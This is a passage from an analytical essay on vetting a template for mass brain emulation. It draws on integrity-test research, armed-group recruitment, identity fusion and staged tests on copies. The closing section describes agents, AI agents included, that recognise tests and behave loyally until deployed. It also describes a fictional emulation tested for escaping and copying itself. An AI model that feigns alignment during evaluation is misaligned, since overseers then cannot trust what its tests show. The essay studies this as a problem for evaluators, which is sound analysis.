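| Misconduct that people admitted | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Misconduct from other sources | 0.32 | 0.11 (other people's reports), 0.15 (employee records) |

In both reviews, the tests predicted what people admitted much better than what others had seen or recorded. This is partly because employers do not catch every thief, so their records are incomplete. But people who are candid on the questionnaire are probably also candid when a researcher asks what they have stolen, so the higher figures may partly reflect candour. Ones and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.99 in one group of studies, where current employees took the direct kind of test and admitted their misconduct at about the same time. It is hard to believe that a short questionnaire predicts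 behaviour almost perfectly.

The studies closest to a sponsor's situation tested applicants, waited, and then checked their conduct without relying on their own accounts. From these studies, Ones and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.39 for direct tests and 0.29 for personality-based ones. For theft alone, the coefficient for direct tests was 0.13. They thought this might be too low because records of theft are unreliable, but calculated that correcting for even very unreliable records would raise it only to 0.20.

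Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran replied in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012) that the later review by Van Iddekinge's team had analysed only part of the available data and had included scales that were not integrity tests. If they are right, the lower figures understate what a good test can do. However, Van Iddekinge's team also found that results varied with who had done the research. The coefficient for predicting job performance was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others.

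Recent work has also lowered some of the older estimates. Employees' scores may vary less than applicants' scores, which hides part of the link between scores and performance, so researchers adjust the coefficient upwards. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that the usual adjustment was much too large because researchers had based it on studies of applicants hired on the test itself. About 80 percent of studies test existing staff, whom employers had usually hired by some other method, so their scores vary nearly as much as applicants' scores.

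*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), by the same team, estimates the correlation between integrity tests and job performance at 0.31, down from 0.41 in an influential 1998 summary. The correlation varied so much between workplaces that the team expects it to be below 0.05 in about one in ten. This revision concerns only job performance, but Ones and colleagues adjusted their misconduct figures in a similar way to the 1998 figure, so those may also be somewhat too high.

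The larger problem for a sponsor is that these studies mostly counted things like theft, absence and lateness as misconduct. Most of the coefficients in the 1992 report came from service industries, especially retail. A shop worker who never steals stock might still betray a government for a large enough sum. Ones and colleagues suspect that the tests mainly measure conscientiousness, and a devoted infiltrator might be very conscientious.

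The tests predict applicants' conduct even though applicants have every reason to give the answers an employer wants to hear, so ordinary faking does not make the tests useless. But these results are averages over thousands of applicants who had little to gain by preparing carefully. A sponsor who chooses one person has to worry about the few who would prepare for years.

### What an investigator can find out

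Employers with more at stake investigate a candidate's life as well as asking him questions. For a top-secret security clearance, investigators interview the candidate's colleagues, friends, neighbours and current or former spouses at length, review medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes order a polygraph test (Althaus and Baumann 2020, *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*). Applicants for routine jobs would not tolerate this much intrusion.

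A candidate can rehearse his own answers much more easily than he can control what a former wife or an old neighbour will say. A sponsor choosing only one template could afford to interview far more of these people about each finalist than a government can.

Knowing what the answers imply is harder. The National Research Council committee said that vetting a new recruit means predicting one kind of behaviour from another, such as future spying from past drug use. It found no explicit theory connecting the two, let alone evidence for one. The committee was criticising polygraph tests for job applicants, but an investigator who reads a candidate's old arrest record has to make the same kind of inference.

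Screening applicants also can't detect disloyalty that develops after they join. A good investigator has some chance of catching an applicant who wants the post in order to spy, because his deception has already begun. If a man is loyal when he joins but starts selling secrets ten years later, after a divorce and a run of debts, there was nothing to find when he applied. Employers can reinvestigate their staff every few years, but a sponsor can investigate the living template only until the scan.

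Combining several methods ought to work better than relying on one. Doctors often screen many patients with a cheap, imperfect test and then give a more accurate one to those who test positive. The committee thought security agencies might do something similar, but found no serious research on it. It also noted that no accurate second test existed for people who failed a polygraph.

### Why the most dangerous people may pass

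Althaus and Baumann were worried about dictators and other powerful people rather than disloyal clerks. They define malevolent people as those who score very high on at least some of the four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They want "manipulation-proof" tests of these traits, which a clever person cannot easily cheat, so that organisations can keep such people out of powerful positions. They suggest using these tests on the first people to be emulated, among others.

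Most of today's tests are interviews or questionnaires in which people describe themselves, so an intelligent malevolent person can lie. Asking former colleagues is better, but he may have charmed them, or he could bribe or persuade them to lie. Psychologists have tried tests that measure how people perform on a task without telling them which trait it reveals. Althaus and Baumann conclude, from what they call a cursory reading of the research, that the few tests of this kind have low validity.

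Brain scans would probably be harder to fool. A scan might show, for example, that someone feels pleasure or no distress at the sight of another person in pain. Althaus and Baumann think such tests would need substantial scientific progress. They also note that to learn what a malevolent brain looks like, researchers would have to start with people whom doctors have already diagnosed, and those people are probably not typical of malevolent people in general.

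Doctors usually diagnose psychopathy after someone has committed a crime or run into severe problems, so they miss psychopaths who control their impulses and stay out of trouble. A widely used psychopathy checklist has 20 items in two groups. One covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and unrealistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think people who score high on the first group and low on the second are probably more dangerous than people who score high on both.

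A sponsor wants competent and emotionally stable copies, so it will reject impulsive and erratic candidates early. The malevolent candidates who remain will be the calm, able ones, who are the most likely to hide their malevolence.

It is hard to know how common such people are, since by definition they rarely appear in studies. Althaus and Baumann rely partly on history for their claim that people are bad at spotting malevolence. Truman got the impression that Stalin "would stand by his agreements", and many Western intellectuals praised Stalin, Mussolini and other dictators. But politicians may have said such things for diplomatic reasons, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. Most of these admirers also knew the dictators from a distance or through propaganda, whereas a sponsor could talk to people who had lived with the candidate.

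Even a perfect test of malevolence would not measure loyalty. The altruist described earlier would pass it and still refuse some of the sponsor's orders, while a sadist who worshipped the leader would fail it, though the leader might find him perfectly reliable. Althaus and Baumann mention the related problems that some organisations benefit from ruthless people and that a government could use such tests to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

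### What a very high score is worth

Suppose the sponsor tests 30,000 people and chooses the one with the highest score. That score will probably be about four standard deviations above the average. (The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) The person's true loyalty is probably closer to the average than their score is, because the score also depends on other things, such as luck, mood, or a knack for sounding sincere, and whoever comes top of 30,000 people has probably been lucky in those too. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

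If true loyalty and test scores both follow a bell curve and are linearly related, a candidate's expected loyalty is his score multiplied by the correlation between the test and true loyalty, with score and loyalty both measured in standard deviations from the average. With a correlation of 0.4, someone who scores 4 is expected to be 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 standard deviations above average in loyalty. About one person in 18 is that loyal, though the sponsor had to test about 30,000 people to find someone with that score.

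The uncertainty around that figure is also large. Among people with the same score, true loyalty still varies, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92. The expected value is 1.6 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.75, of these smaller standard deviations above average loyalty. On a bell curve, about 4 percent of cases fall more than 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the sponsor would have about one chance in 25 of filling a ministry with copies of somebody less loyal than the average person.

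The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger test, using a candidate who scores 4. Integrity tests had a coefficient of 0.13 for theft alone, and 0.4 is close to their best figure for misconduct in general among applicants. The coefficient of 0.6 is hypothetical.

| Correlation with true loyalty | Expected loyalty (standard deviations above average) | Chance of being below average | Chance of being in the top 5 percent |
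|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.5 | 30% | 13% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 4% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.1% | 83% |

Testing more people helps only a little. The best score among ten million people would be just over 5, so with a correlation of 0.4 the winner's expected loyalty would rise from 1.6 to about 2.1. The sponsor would do better to test the original 30,000 with the hypothetical 0.6 test. It should therefore spend much of the money it saved by hiring only one person on better tests and longer observation, if such tests can be developed.

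Using several tests would also help if their errors were unrelated. Five tests that each had a correlation of 0.4 with loyalty would together have a correlation of about 0.7. But a charming liar can fool the interviewer, the former colleagues and the psychologist alike. Their reports would then all be wrong for the same reason, and adding more of them would help very little.

Deliberate deception also breaks the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. Suppose 10,000 people volunteer, and ten of them are infiltrators whom a rival has coached to get almost perfect scores. About 100 of the other volunteers score in the top 1 percent honestly. Infiltrators are one in a thousand of the volunteers but about one in eleven of the top scorers. If the sponsor considers only people who score as high as the top 0.1 percent of honest volunteers, about ten honest people remain and about half of the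 finalists are infiltrators. Raising the pass mark helps only if the test is harder for an infiltrator than for a sincere volunteer. Some armed groups apply this idea when they demand sacrifices from recruits as signs of commitment.

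## How do armed groups and sects find people who will sacrifice themselves?

An armed group that demands a sacrifice from its recruits wants one that a believer will make and a spy will not. Economists and biologists call this costly signalling. Anyone can declare devotion, so a declaration is weak evidence of it. *Cooperating to show that you care* explains that a signal is honest when sending it is worthwhile for honest senders but not for dishonest ones. For example, a good fighter is less likely than a poor one to get hurt in a brawl, so readiness to fight is a fairly honest sign of ability.

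However unpleasant a demand is, it tests commitment well only if it is much less unpleasant for a believer than for an impostor. *Why aren't we all hutterites* (Sosis, 2003) starts from the anthropologist William Irons's idea that religious rituals are "hard-to-fake" signs of commitment. A devout man who fasts for a month thinks he is pleasing God, which makes the hunger easier to bear, while an impostor does not have that comfort.

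Suppose, with invented numbers, that a movement asks recruits for unpaid service in a remote camp. A believer gains 100 from a place in the movement and loses only 40 for each year in the camp, because he values much of what he does there. A spy loses 130 for each year, and a rival has promised him 200 for getting in.

| Years of service demanded | Believer's net gain | Spy's net gain |
|---|---|---|
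| 1 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | −60 |
| 3 | −20 | −190 |

Requiring two years of service admits the believer and keeps out the spy. One year would admit both, and three would keep out both. The believer will serve at most two and a half years, which would cost the spy 325, so if the rival pays the spy more than that, no length of service will admit the believer and exclude the spy. If the camp cost both men 40 a year, a spy paid 200 would serve up to five years, and terms of between two and a half and five years would admit only spies.

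Infiltration is a serious problem for someone choosing a template, because copying would turn one spy into a million. A rival could therefore afford to spend far more on paying or training him than on a spy among ordinary clerks, and a sacrifice that deters ordinary infiltrators may not deter him.

### How al-Qaida screened recruits in Saudi Arabia

The best-documented case of this kind of screening is al-Qaida on the Arabian Peninsula, which fought the Saudi state between 2002 and 2006. In *The recruiter's dilemma*, Thomas Hegghammer (2013) studies how its recruiters decided whom to trust. They needed men, but approaching a stranger could get a recruiter arrested, and one informer could expose the whole organisation. They wanted people who were willing to fight, loyal and vigilant, but they could not observe those qualities directly.

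No recruiter left an account of his methods, so Hegghammer worked from indirect evidence. He read the group's entire propaganda output, including 52 magazine issues and 18 films, and collected its stories about how members had joined, many of them from biographies of dead fighters. He added interviews that Saudi media had conducted with captured militants. From these sources he listed 260 people and studied the 69 best-known and most active more closely. Both kinds of source are slanted, since the group was glorifying its members and the government was trying to discredit them.

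The group ran websites and magazines with editors' email addresses, yet Hegghammer found no case of anyone joining online. Its leaders apologised for being unable to accept offers made over the internet and told people to form their own cells. Hegghammer thinks this was because nobody could check what a correspondent had sacrificed for his convictions. The recruiters also largely stopped recruiting in mosques after October 2002, when the police began watching them more closely. They met most recruits at private lectures by radical preachers and at evening gatherings of men who had fought in Afghanistan, Bosnia or Chechnya. The police couldn't observe these meetings, a newcomer needed a friend to bring him, and an impostor caught lying would have been outnumbered.

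Recruiters trusted experience of fighting abroad more than any other sign. At least 38 of the 69 core members had it. These men had given up their savings, time with their families and often their job prospects, and those who went after about 1993 had also risked arrest on returning. Recruiters could not recognise a veteran by sight, so they steered the conversation towards the wars and listened. A real veteran knew the people and places, and others who had been there could check his stories. He could also handle the weapons used in Afghanistan, which few other Saudis could, because Saudi Arabia had no conscription and its forces used American arms. And he knew the songs, poems and war stories that fighters had recited to one another in the camps. An impostor could learn some of this, but to learn all of it he would have to spend a lot of time with veterans, who would form their own opinion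 of him.

A veteran could also vouch for someone who had never fought. Other recruits proved themselves by trying to reach the war in Iraq, or by planning an attack of their own before the group found them.

Religious observance was necessary, but so many Saudis were devout that it did not set fighters apart. Radical talk counted for even less. Hegghammer notes that some of the loudest preachers of 2001 and 2002 fell silent when the fighting began in 2003.

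Candidates who passed then went through what Hegghammer calls costly induction. The group asked some to lend a car or phone to a wanted man, or to hide him in the family home, which made them criminals in the eyes of a state they expected to torture them. From early 2003 it also ran camps where recruits lived full time. They sang, recited poetry and told stories while trainers watched how moved they were. The training was not physically harsh. The group admired members who wept during the recitations or while reciting the Quran. Hegghammer argues that weeping is hard to fake, but that it was a good sign only in the culture where the group worked, because people in other cultures would think it odd in a fighter.

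The study has no record of rejected candidates or of informers who got through, so it cannot show how often these signs misled the recruiters. Most core members had fought abroad, which shows whom the group preferred but not whether those men were more loyal than the rest. Hegghammer says none of the signs that recruiters could pick up in conversation was impossible to fake.

War experience was also misleading in one respect. Most Saudi veterans had made real sacrifices, but they had gone abroad to defend other Muslims and would have refused this group's orders to fight at home. A sponsor who hires a decorated soldier faces the same problem, because the risks she took for her country may be weak evidence of what she would do for the sponsor.

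The recruiters could use signs that arose by accident, before anyone had thought of using them as tests. Someone who learned poems in a Bosnian trench in 1993 didn't learn them to pass an interview ten years later. A sponsor would lack this advantage if it announced that it was looking for a template, because every infiltrator would then have reason to study the sponsor's past choices. It would do better to examine what candidates gave up before the job existed.

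### Which demands held communes together

Religious groups make demands that look wasteful to outsiders, such as odd clothing, restricted diets and rules about sex. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argues, in *The Market for Martyrs* and in earlier work on strict churches, that these demands select committed people and keep them committed. Much of what a congregation offers, such as fellowship, help in bad times and the pleasure of worshipping with enthusiastic people, comes from the members themselves. Half-hearted members take these things and give little back, and a church cannot easily tell who they are. If it forbids alcohol and requires odd clothing, the half-hearted leave, and the remaining members gain more from one another than they lose by following the rules. The rules also make life outside the group less attractive, because people who dress oddly get fewer invitations.

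Communes allow a test of this, since a commune whose members stop working for one another soon breaks up. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) uses historical records of 83 nineteenth-century American communes and the constraints and rituals each imposed. These included giving up alcohol, tobacco or meat, surrendering possessions, following dress rules and limiting contact with outsiders. Religious communes that made more of these demands lasted longer, and no single rule explained the result. Among secular communes, extra demands made no difference to survival.

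Sosis has suggested that the difference lies in how members justify their sacrifices. A religious rule rests on claims that nobody can disprove, while members of a secular commune can ask whether giving up coffee does any good and vote to drop the rule. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge had similarly argued that a poor harvest doesn't count against a reward promised in the next life, whereas a commune that promises a better life on earth has to deliver one.

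Later evidence is less clear. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) traced 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000, by which time 85 had disbanded. Religious communes survived more often than non-religious ones, 86 percent against 78 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for size, age and land ownership. Joining fees and income sharing did not significantly predict survival either. Communes that were larger, older or owned their land were more likely to last.

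That result does not refute the nineteenth-century one. Missing data left only 233 communes in the main analysis, and the estimated effect of religion was still positive. Controlling for age may also hide part of religion's effect, if religious communes were older because religion had helped them survive. The data came from a voluntary directory that omitted monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a strict Christian sect that holds property in common, so many of the most demanding groups were missing. Bader and colleagues also had no measure of how strict each group's beliefs were. Still, the modern data suggest that whether a group holds together may depend as much on its size and property as on what it asks of members.

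Secular groups can have effective rituals too. *Explaining costly religious practices* reviews experiments in which members of Israeli kibbutzim (collective farms) played a game that rewarded them for taking from a shared pot. In religious kibbutzim, people who attended synagogue more often took less, as did people in secular kibbutzim who ate more often in the communal dining hall.

None of these studies can separate the two effects of strictness, because people chose their own communes. Experiments can assign the costs at random. Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022), in *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, had 372 Czech students choose whether to play a cooperation game in a group that wasted money as a sign of commitment or in one that did not. They concluded that such signals can help cooperative people find each other. LEVYNA, the laboratory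 at Masaryk University in Brno where Lang works, has since reported three more experiments with over 2,200 people. Under time pressure, expensive signals separated cooperators from selfish players more clearly, but did not consistently predict who would cooperate afterwards. When players had time to think, cooperators tended to choose cheap signals, which were better predictors. The stakes were small sums of money, far less than a career or a life, but the results cast doubt on the assumption that a bigger sacrifice always means a more reliable person.

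A ministry or firm choosing a template resembles a secular commune more than a church. It can ask candidates to live frugally and cut ties with friends for several years, and the half-hearted will drop out. But without a belief that makes the hardship meaningful, those who stay may be merely very patient or very ambitious.

### Measuring the will to die

Psychologists have tried to measure commitment directly. Their leading concept is identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that an attack on the group feels like an attack on oneself. *Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate* (2025) distinguishes it from ordinary group membership by the intensity of members' personal ties and by the sense that acting for the group is acting for oneself. A man can be proud to be French without feeling that any particular Frenchman is his brother, whereas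 fused people do feel that kind of kinship with other members.

*What Sustains Wars* (2025) describes the simplest test, which uses pictures. Respondents see several drawings of a small circle labelled "Me" and a larger one for the group, each with a different amount of overlap, and choose the drawing that fits. A value, such as freedom, can replace the group. Researchers then compare the answers with a measure of extreme commitment. *Engaging in extreme activism in support of others’ political struggles* lists the usual measures: agreeing with statements about fighting and dying for the group, choosing to sacrifice oneself in an imaginary runaway-trolley accident, and actually joining a battalion.

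*Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (2021) used six online surveys to compare identity fusion (a feeling of oneness with a group or cause) with two rival explanations, sacred values (values a person refuses to trade for money or comfort) and moral convictions. All three were associated with endorsing fighting and dying for a cause, and fusion was the best predictor. The paper acknowledges that the fusion questionnaire may just be a better-made instrument than the other two. Unlike joining a battalion, ticking a box about dying in an online survey requires no sacrifice, so by the logic of costly signs it is weak evidence of what the respondent would do.

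In *Brothers in Arms*, Whitehouse, McQuinn and colleagues (2014) surveyed 179 members of Libyan battalions that had fought against Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Nearly all chose the picture showing complete overlap between themselves and the group, both for their families and for their battalions. When asked which group they were most fused with, almost half of the frontline fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28 percent of the men who had worked in support roles, such as supplies and repairs.

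These men had actually risked death, rather than just saying they would. But the researchers met them after the fighting, and cannot tell whether they were fused before they went to the front or became fused there. The second explanation has independent support. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* (2017) tested a mathematical model on military veterans, members of college fraternities and sororities, football fans, martial artists and twins, and reports that going through painful experiences together produces fusion. If that is right, much of a soldier's devotion develops after he enlists, so no recruiter could have detected it by testing him.

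The anthropologist Scott Atran and his collaborators call people who are fused with a group and share its sacred values "devoted actors." For *The Devoted Actor's Will to Fight*, Gómez and colleagues (2017) interviewed a few dozen men fighting the Islamic State in Iraq, as well as captured Islamic State fighters, and then surveyed thousands of Spanish civilians. They asked people how much they would sacrifice for a cause, from money and comfort to leaving their family to suffer to carrying out a suicide attack. They also asked them to choose between a value and the people they were fused with. The most committed fighters said they would give up even family for the value, and they judged an army's strength more by its conviction than by its weapons.

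A man who puts a value above his own comrades, as in the Iraqi results, would presumably be a better template than one who would die for his battalion, as in the Libyan results, because the first man's motive does not depend on belonging to a particular unit. But he is also the man most likely to defy a sponsor who compromises on that value. The Iraqi evidence comes from a small number of interviews about hypothetical choices, though the fighters' presence at the front made their answers more credible than a student's would be.

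Even strongly fused people do not routinely sacrifice themselves. *Assessing Violence Risk among Far-Right Extremists* describes the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse's "fusion-plus-threat" model, in which fusion leads to violence when the person also believes the group is in danger. People in a quiet office face no such danger. The theory also holds that fusion is close to permanent, but *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (2025) disputes in its title how long the effect of a shared ordeal lasts.

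### People who tried to blow themselves up

Suicide attackers whose bombs failed are among the clearest examples of people willing to die. In *Personality Characteristics of "Self Martyrs"/"Suicide Bombers" and Organizers of Suicide Attacks*, the Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari and colleagues (2010) used clinical interviews and personality tests to compare 15 Palestinians imprisoned after failed or foiled suicide attacks with 12 prisoners convicted of other political violence and 14 men who had organised suicide attacks.

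The would-be bombers were not the most determined of the three groups. Merari's team judged most of them to have dependent or avoidant personalities, which made them unusually open to pressure from leaders, friends and public opinion. Others were impulsive and emotionally unstable. Some showed suicidal tendencies, which none of the other prisoners did, and symptoms of depression were more common among them than among the men convicted of other violence. The organisers, who had sent others to die, scored higher than the would-be bombers on ego strength, the ability to cope with stress and frustration.

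Merari has also described how organisations kept volunteers from backing out. Shortly before an attack, handlers had the volunteer write farewell letters and record a video announcing his death. Changing his mind would then have shamed him in front of his family and friends, and the handlers stayed close to him until he set off.

Fifteen people is a small sample, and those who fail or get caught may differ from those who succeed. Prison alone can't explain the depression, because the comparison groups were in prison too, but having failed might. Iannaccone cites studies against the idea that religious self-sacrifice comes from depression or other mental illness. Robert Brym and Bader Araj, sociologists who interviewed relatives and friends of Palestinian bombers, also disputed the claim that the bombers were suicidal.

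If Merari is even partly right, however, a sponsor who looked for people willing to die would find some who were willing because somebody had persuaded them. Other people could persuade a copy of such a person just as easily. The copy would also lack the required emotional stability, and a depressed template might accept deletion for reasons that made it useless for any other work.

### What a copy would wake up without

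In these cases, people gave up their lives or their freedom with particular comrades beside them, for a group they thought was in danger, and often after a ceremony or a promise that was hard to take back. The scan would copy the memory of this, but the comrades would not be there when the copy woke. The evidence from fighters suggests that much of their willingness came from their situation, whereas Shulman's suggestion that a patriot might die a hundred million times assumes that willingness is a trait of the soldier. All of that evidence concerns living people, so applying it to copies is an inference.

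A sponsor could try to recreate the situation. Shulman proposed saving an emulation at its moment of peak productivity, and a sponsor could equally save one at its moment of peak devotion, an hour after it had sworn an oath. Every copy would then start work with the oath fresh in its mind. The comrades are harder to supply. The sponsor could scan them too, but would then have to vet a dozen people instead of one. The copies could be comrades to each other, since they all remember the same ordeals. However, each remembers going through them beside other people, who are now missing. Twins, whom the 2017 study included, are the nearest human parallel, but they suffered together as two people.

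If copies did bond in this way, the sponsor might not benefit. Many of the Libyan frontline fighters felt closer to the men who had shared the danger with them than to their own families. A sponsor who put its copies through hardship to strengthen their commitment would not share that hardship, and might even be its cause.

The safer candidate is someone who has made sacrifices to keep a commitment in several different settings, including at least one with nobody watching and no comrades nearby, such as years in solitary confinement refusing to name friends. Few people have been in a position to show this, and those who have usually did so by resisting a government or an employer much like the sponsor.

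## What could be tested on copies that cannot be tested on a person?

A sponsor that has scanned a candidate can create a test instead of waiting for one to arise in his life. It can put a copy in a simulated prison cell, with no comrades and apparently no observers, and see whether the copy gives up its friends' names. If the result is ambiguous, the sponsor can start another copy from the same saved state and try again.

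If the scan kills the person, tests on copies come too late to help decide whom to scan. A sponsor could scan five finalists and use the tests to choose one, but the four whose copies were not chosen would also have died.

Shulman lists three ways to learn where copies' loyalties lie: exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation software. He gives them one sentence and does not explain how any of them would work, so the details here are mostly inferences from what could be done with a saved state. Numbers are illustrative unless attributed.

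### What each method needs

The simplest method is to give copies the questionnaires and interviews that employers use now, as often as the sponsor likes. A candidate may score badly because he slept poorly, or well because he liked the interviewer. Testing copies saved on many different days, with many interviewers, would average out these effects. Copies from a single saved state would not be enough, because they all share its mood. If a test has a correlation of 0.4 with loyalty, and a person's scores on two different days have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, removing all the day-to-day noise would raise the correlation with loyalty only to 0.4 ÷ √0.8, or about 0.45. Repeated testing would not correct for a candidate's skill at lying, because every copy would have it.

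Interviews with copies would show far better than interviews with the template whether he can bear being a copy, since before the scan he can only guess. After the scan, the sponsor can tell a copy that it will be deleted by five o'clock and observe how it behaves until then.

A staged situation is a test in which the subject believes that a temptation or threat is real. The setting must be convincing, which is easy to arrange for a clerk who works through documents and messages but much harder for a soldier. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes such tests in unusual detail, in a thought experiment meant to show how badly they would treat the subject. A fictional company in 2080 builds an emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not a copy of any one person. The company tricks her into thinking she has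 escaped into the real world, then gives her apparent chances to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. Later they put her through betrayal, bereavement and social exclusion, and offer groups of her copies chances to collude. The last round of testing takes about ten billion years of the copies' experience.

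Direct observation looks the most powerful, because an emulation's owner can record the activity of every simulated neuron. But the owner also has to know what the activity means. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's account of the method, in which engineers copy the brain's structure and the higher functions follow from it. A team could therefore copy a loyal man perfectly without knowing which of his neurons are involved in his loyalty. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, tentatively suggest that the world would be safer if engineers scanned brains before neuroscientists fully understood them. That order would be worse for a sponsor, who would have to choose a template before anyone could read its loyalties.

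In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that the values of a large mind may be hard to separate from the rest of it, and that detecting differences in values might take a lot of resources.

A sponsor could study how lying appears in brain activity by ordering a thousand copies to lie about something trivial and a thousand to tell the truth, then comparing their brains. This would be much better than a polygraph, because both groups are copies of the same person in the same mood, and the sponsor would be examining the brain rather than a pulse. But it shares a weakness with the mock crimes in polygraph research. A copy that lies on request may not look like a copy that is hiding a plan of its own, and the sponsor has no confirmed examples of that kind of lie from this template. It could study emulations of known traitors, but their brains might show treachery in a different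 way.

### Offering the same bribe twice

A ministry that wants copies of a tax clerk could save his state at nine on a Monday morning, start a copy and let it work for twenty minutes. The copy would then receive a message from a stranger offering $50,000 to alter one company's tax return. Engineers would record what the copy does until ten o'clock, restore the nine o'clock state and run the hour again with one detail changed. They could run each version 500 times and compare the results.

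| What the stranger offers | Copies that altered the return, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0 |
| $5 million | 0 |
| Release of the clerk's brother from jail | 3 |
| Release of the brother, with papers suggesting that the ministry framed him | 140 |

The ministry learns that money does not tempt this clerk and that his loyalty weakens when he thinks the ministry has acted unjustly. The last two versions differ only in the papers, so the ministry also knows that the papers changed his mind.

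Nobody could get this result from a living clerk. After one false bribe he would learn or suspect that it had been a test, and by the fourth he would assume every stranger was testing him. Psychologists call such changes practice effects. Researchers usually avoid them by testing each version on different people, but this takes many more people, and the differences between them blur the comparison. Each copy of the clerk meets the stranger for the first time, and all the copies start in the same state, with the same debts and the same recent experiences.

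The sponsor can also test the exact state it intends to use, because every copy the ministry starts on a working day could begin from the saved state that the engineers tested. They would need to test separately how a copy behaves after hours or months of experience.

Staged situations could also reveal what the template is loyal to, which he may not know himself. For example, the party that promised land reform could show one copy a forged newspaper announcing its deal with the landowners, give another a forged order from an expelled leader, and compare what they do.

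Repeating a test is useful only if something varies. An emulation is software, and if it contains no random element, copies that start from the same state and receive the same messages at the same moments will all do exactly the same thing. Engineers would learn no more from a thousand such runs than from one. They therefore have to vary incidental details, such as the stranger's wording, the time of the message and the work on the clerk's desk.

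Copies may also differ from the person the sponsor chose to scan. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* (2026), an essay written with help from an AI model, argues that neuroscientists know much less about how connections between neurons change over hours and days than about how neurons signal. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for these changes would probably be coherent and recognisable, but its learning, emotions and personality would be altered, as if it had taken a drug for years. A sponsor who ran only short tests could miss this. The sponsor would also have to treat the template's years of faithful service as evidence about somebody slightly different.

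### What a thousand refusals prove

Suppose the engineers vary the details properly, run 1,000 independent trials and see no betrayals. If the true rate of betrayal in such situations is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.3 percent. At any higher rate, the engineers would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one betrayal, so 0.3 percent is the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. When there are no betrayals, dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this limit.

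If a million copies each face one such situation, a betrayal rate of 0.3 percent means 3,000 betrayals. The true number may be zero, but 1,000 trials without a betrayal are not enough to rule out 3,000.

| Clean trials | Highest rate consistent with them (95 percent confidence) | Betrayals if a million copies each face one such situation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | up to about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to about 3,000 |
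| 10,000 | 0.03% | up to about 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | up to about 3 |

The FBI figure mentioned earlier was one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents. To show that copies betray no more than once in 100,000 temptations, a sponsor would need 300,000 trials without a betrayal. If a single betrayal would be a disaster, as it might be in a presidential guard, the sponsor would want the chance that even one among the million betrays to be below 5 percent. Showing that would take about 58 million trials without a betrayal.

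Early emulations might be too expensive to test so thoroughly. The 2026 essay estimates that running one at human speed would take about 20,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, and that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 1,000 one-hour trials would cost $40 million, which a government could easily afford. The 58 million trials would cost more than $2 trillion. Cheaper computers would lower both figures, but a sponsor that deploys a clan as soon as it can afford one will have done little testing.

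These limits apply only to situations like the ones the engineers staged. The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the copies will meet at work, but the engineers staged only situations they thought of. Suppose the clerk would always betray the ministry to protect a child, and one real temptation in 500 involves a child. A random sample of 1,000 temptations would have about an 86 percent chance of including one with a child and exposing the weakness. If the engineers thought only of money and blackmail, they would see 1,000 refusals, and a million working copies would produce about 2,000 betrayals.

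Two quite different men can also have the same failure rate of 0.3 percent. One lapses about once in every 300 temptations, whatever kind they are. The other always gives in to one kind of temptation, which makes up one in 300, and resists all the rest. The sponsor can manage the first man's lapses by checking the copies' work. The second man's weakness is much worse, since anyone who discovers it can use it on every copy at once.

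When the engineers see a betrayal, they can restore the copy to the minute before and replay the scene with small changes to find out what caused the betrayal. A sponsor would do well to keep making the tests harder until a copy fails, because until then it does not know where the limits are.

### Copies that expect to be tested

A template who agreed to the scan knew that he would be copied, and probably knew why. Every copy remembers this, and any copy clever enough to be worth running will wonder whether a bribe offer is a test set by the ministry. Bradley and Saad compare Emma to a prisoner, who has good reason to follow the rules whether or not she shares the prison's aims. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* models a principal who wants to delegate a task to an agent that may not share the principal's aims, and who can run tests before deciding. If the agent knows when it is being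 tested, a disloyal agent behaves just as a loyal one does until the principal deploys it. The model concerns AI agents, but the logic applies to any subject who can recognise a test.

A test can work even if the copy suspects it, provided that the copy cannot tell tests from reality. Suppose a disloyal copy would gain 1 by taking a real bribe and lose 9 by taking a fake one, because the sponsor would then abandon the whole clan. It will refuse whenever it thinks the chance of a test is above 10 percent. If it thinks so both in the laboratory and at work, it will refuse real bribes too. Bradley and Saad's fictional company does this by making sure that Emma is never quite certain she has left the testing environment.

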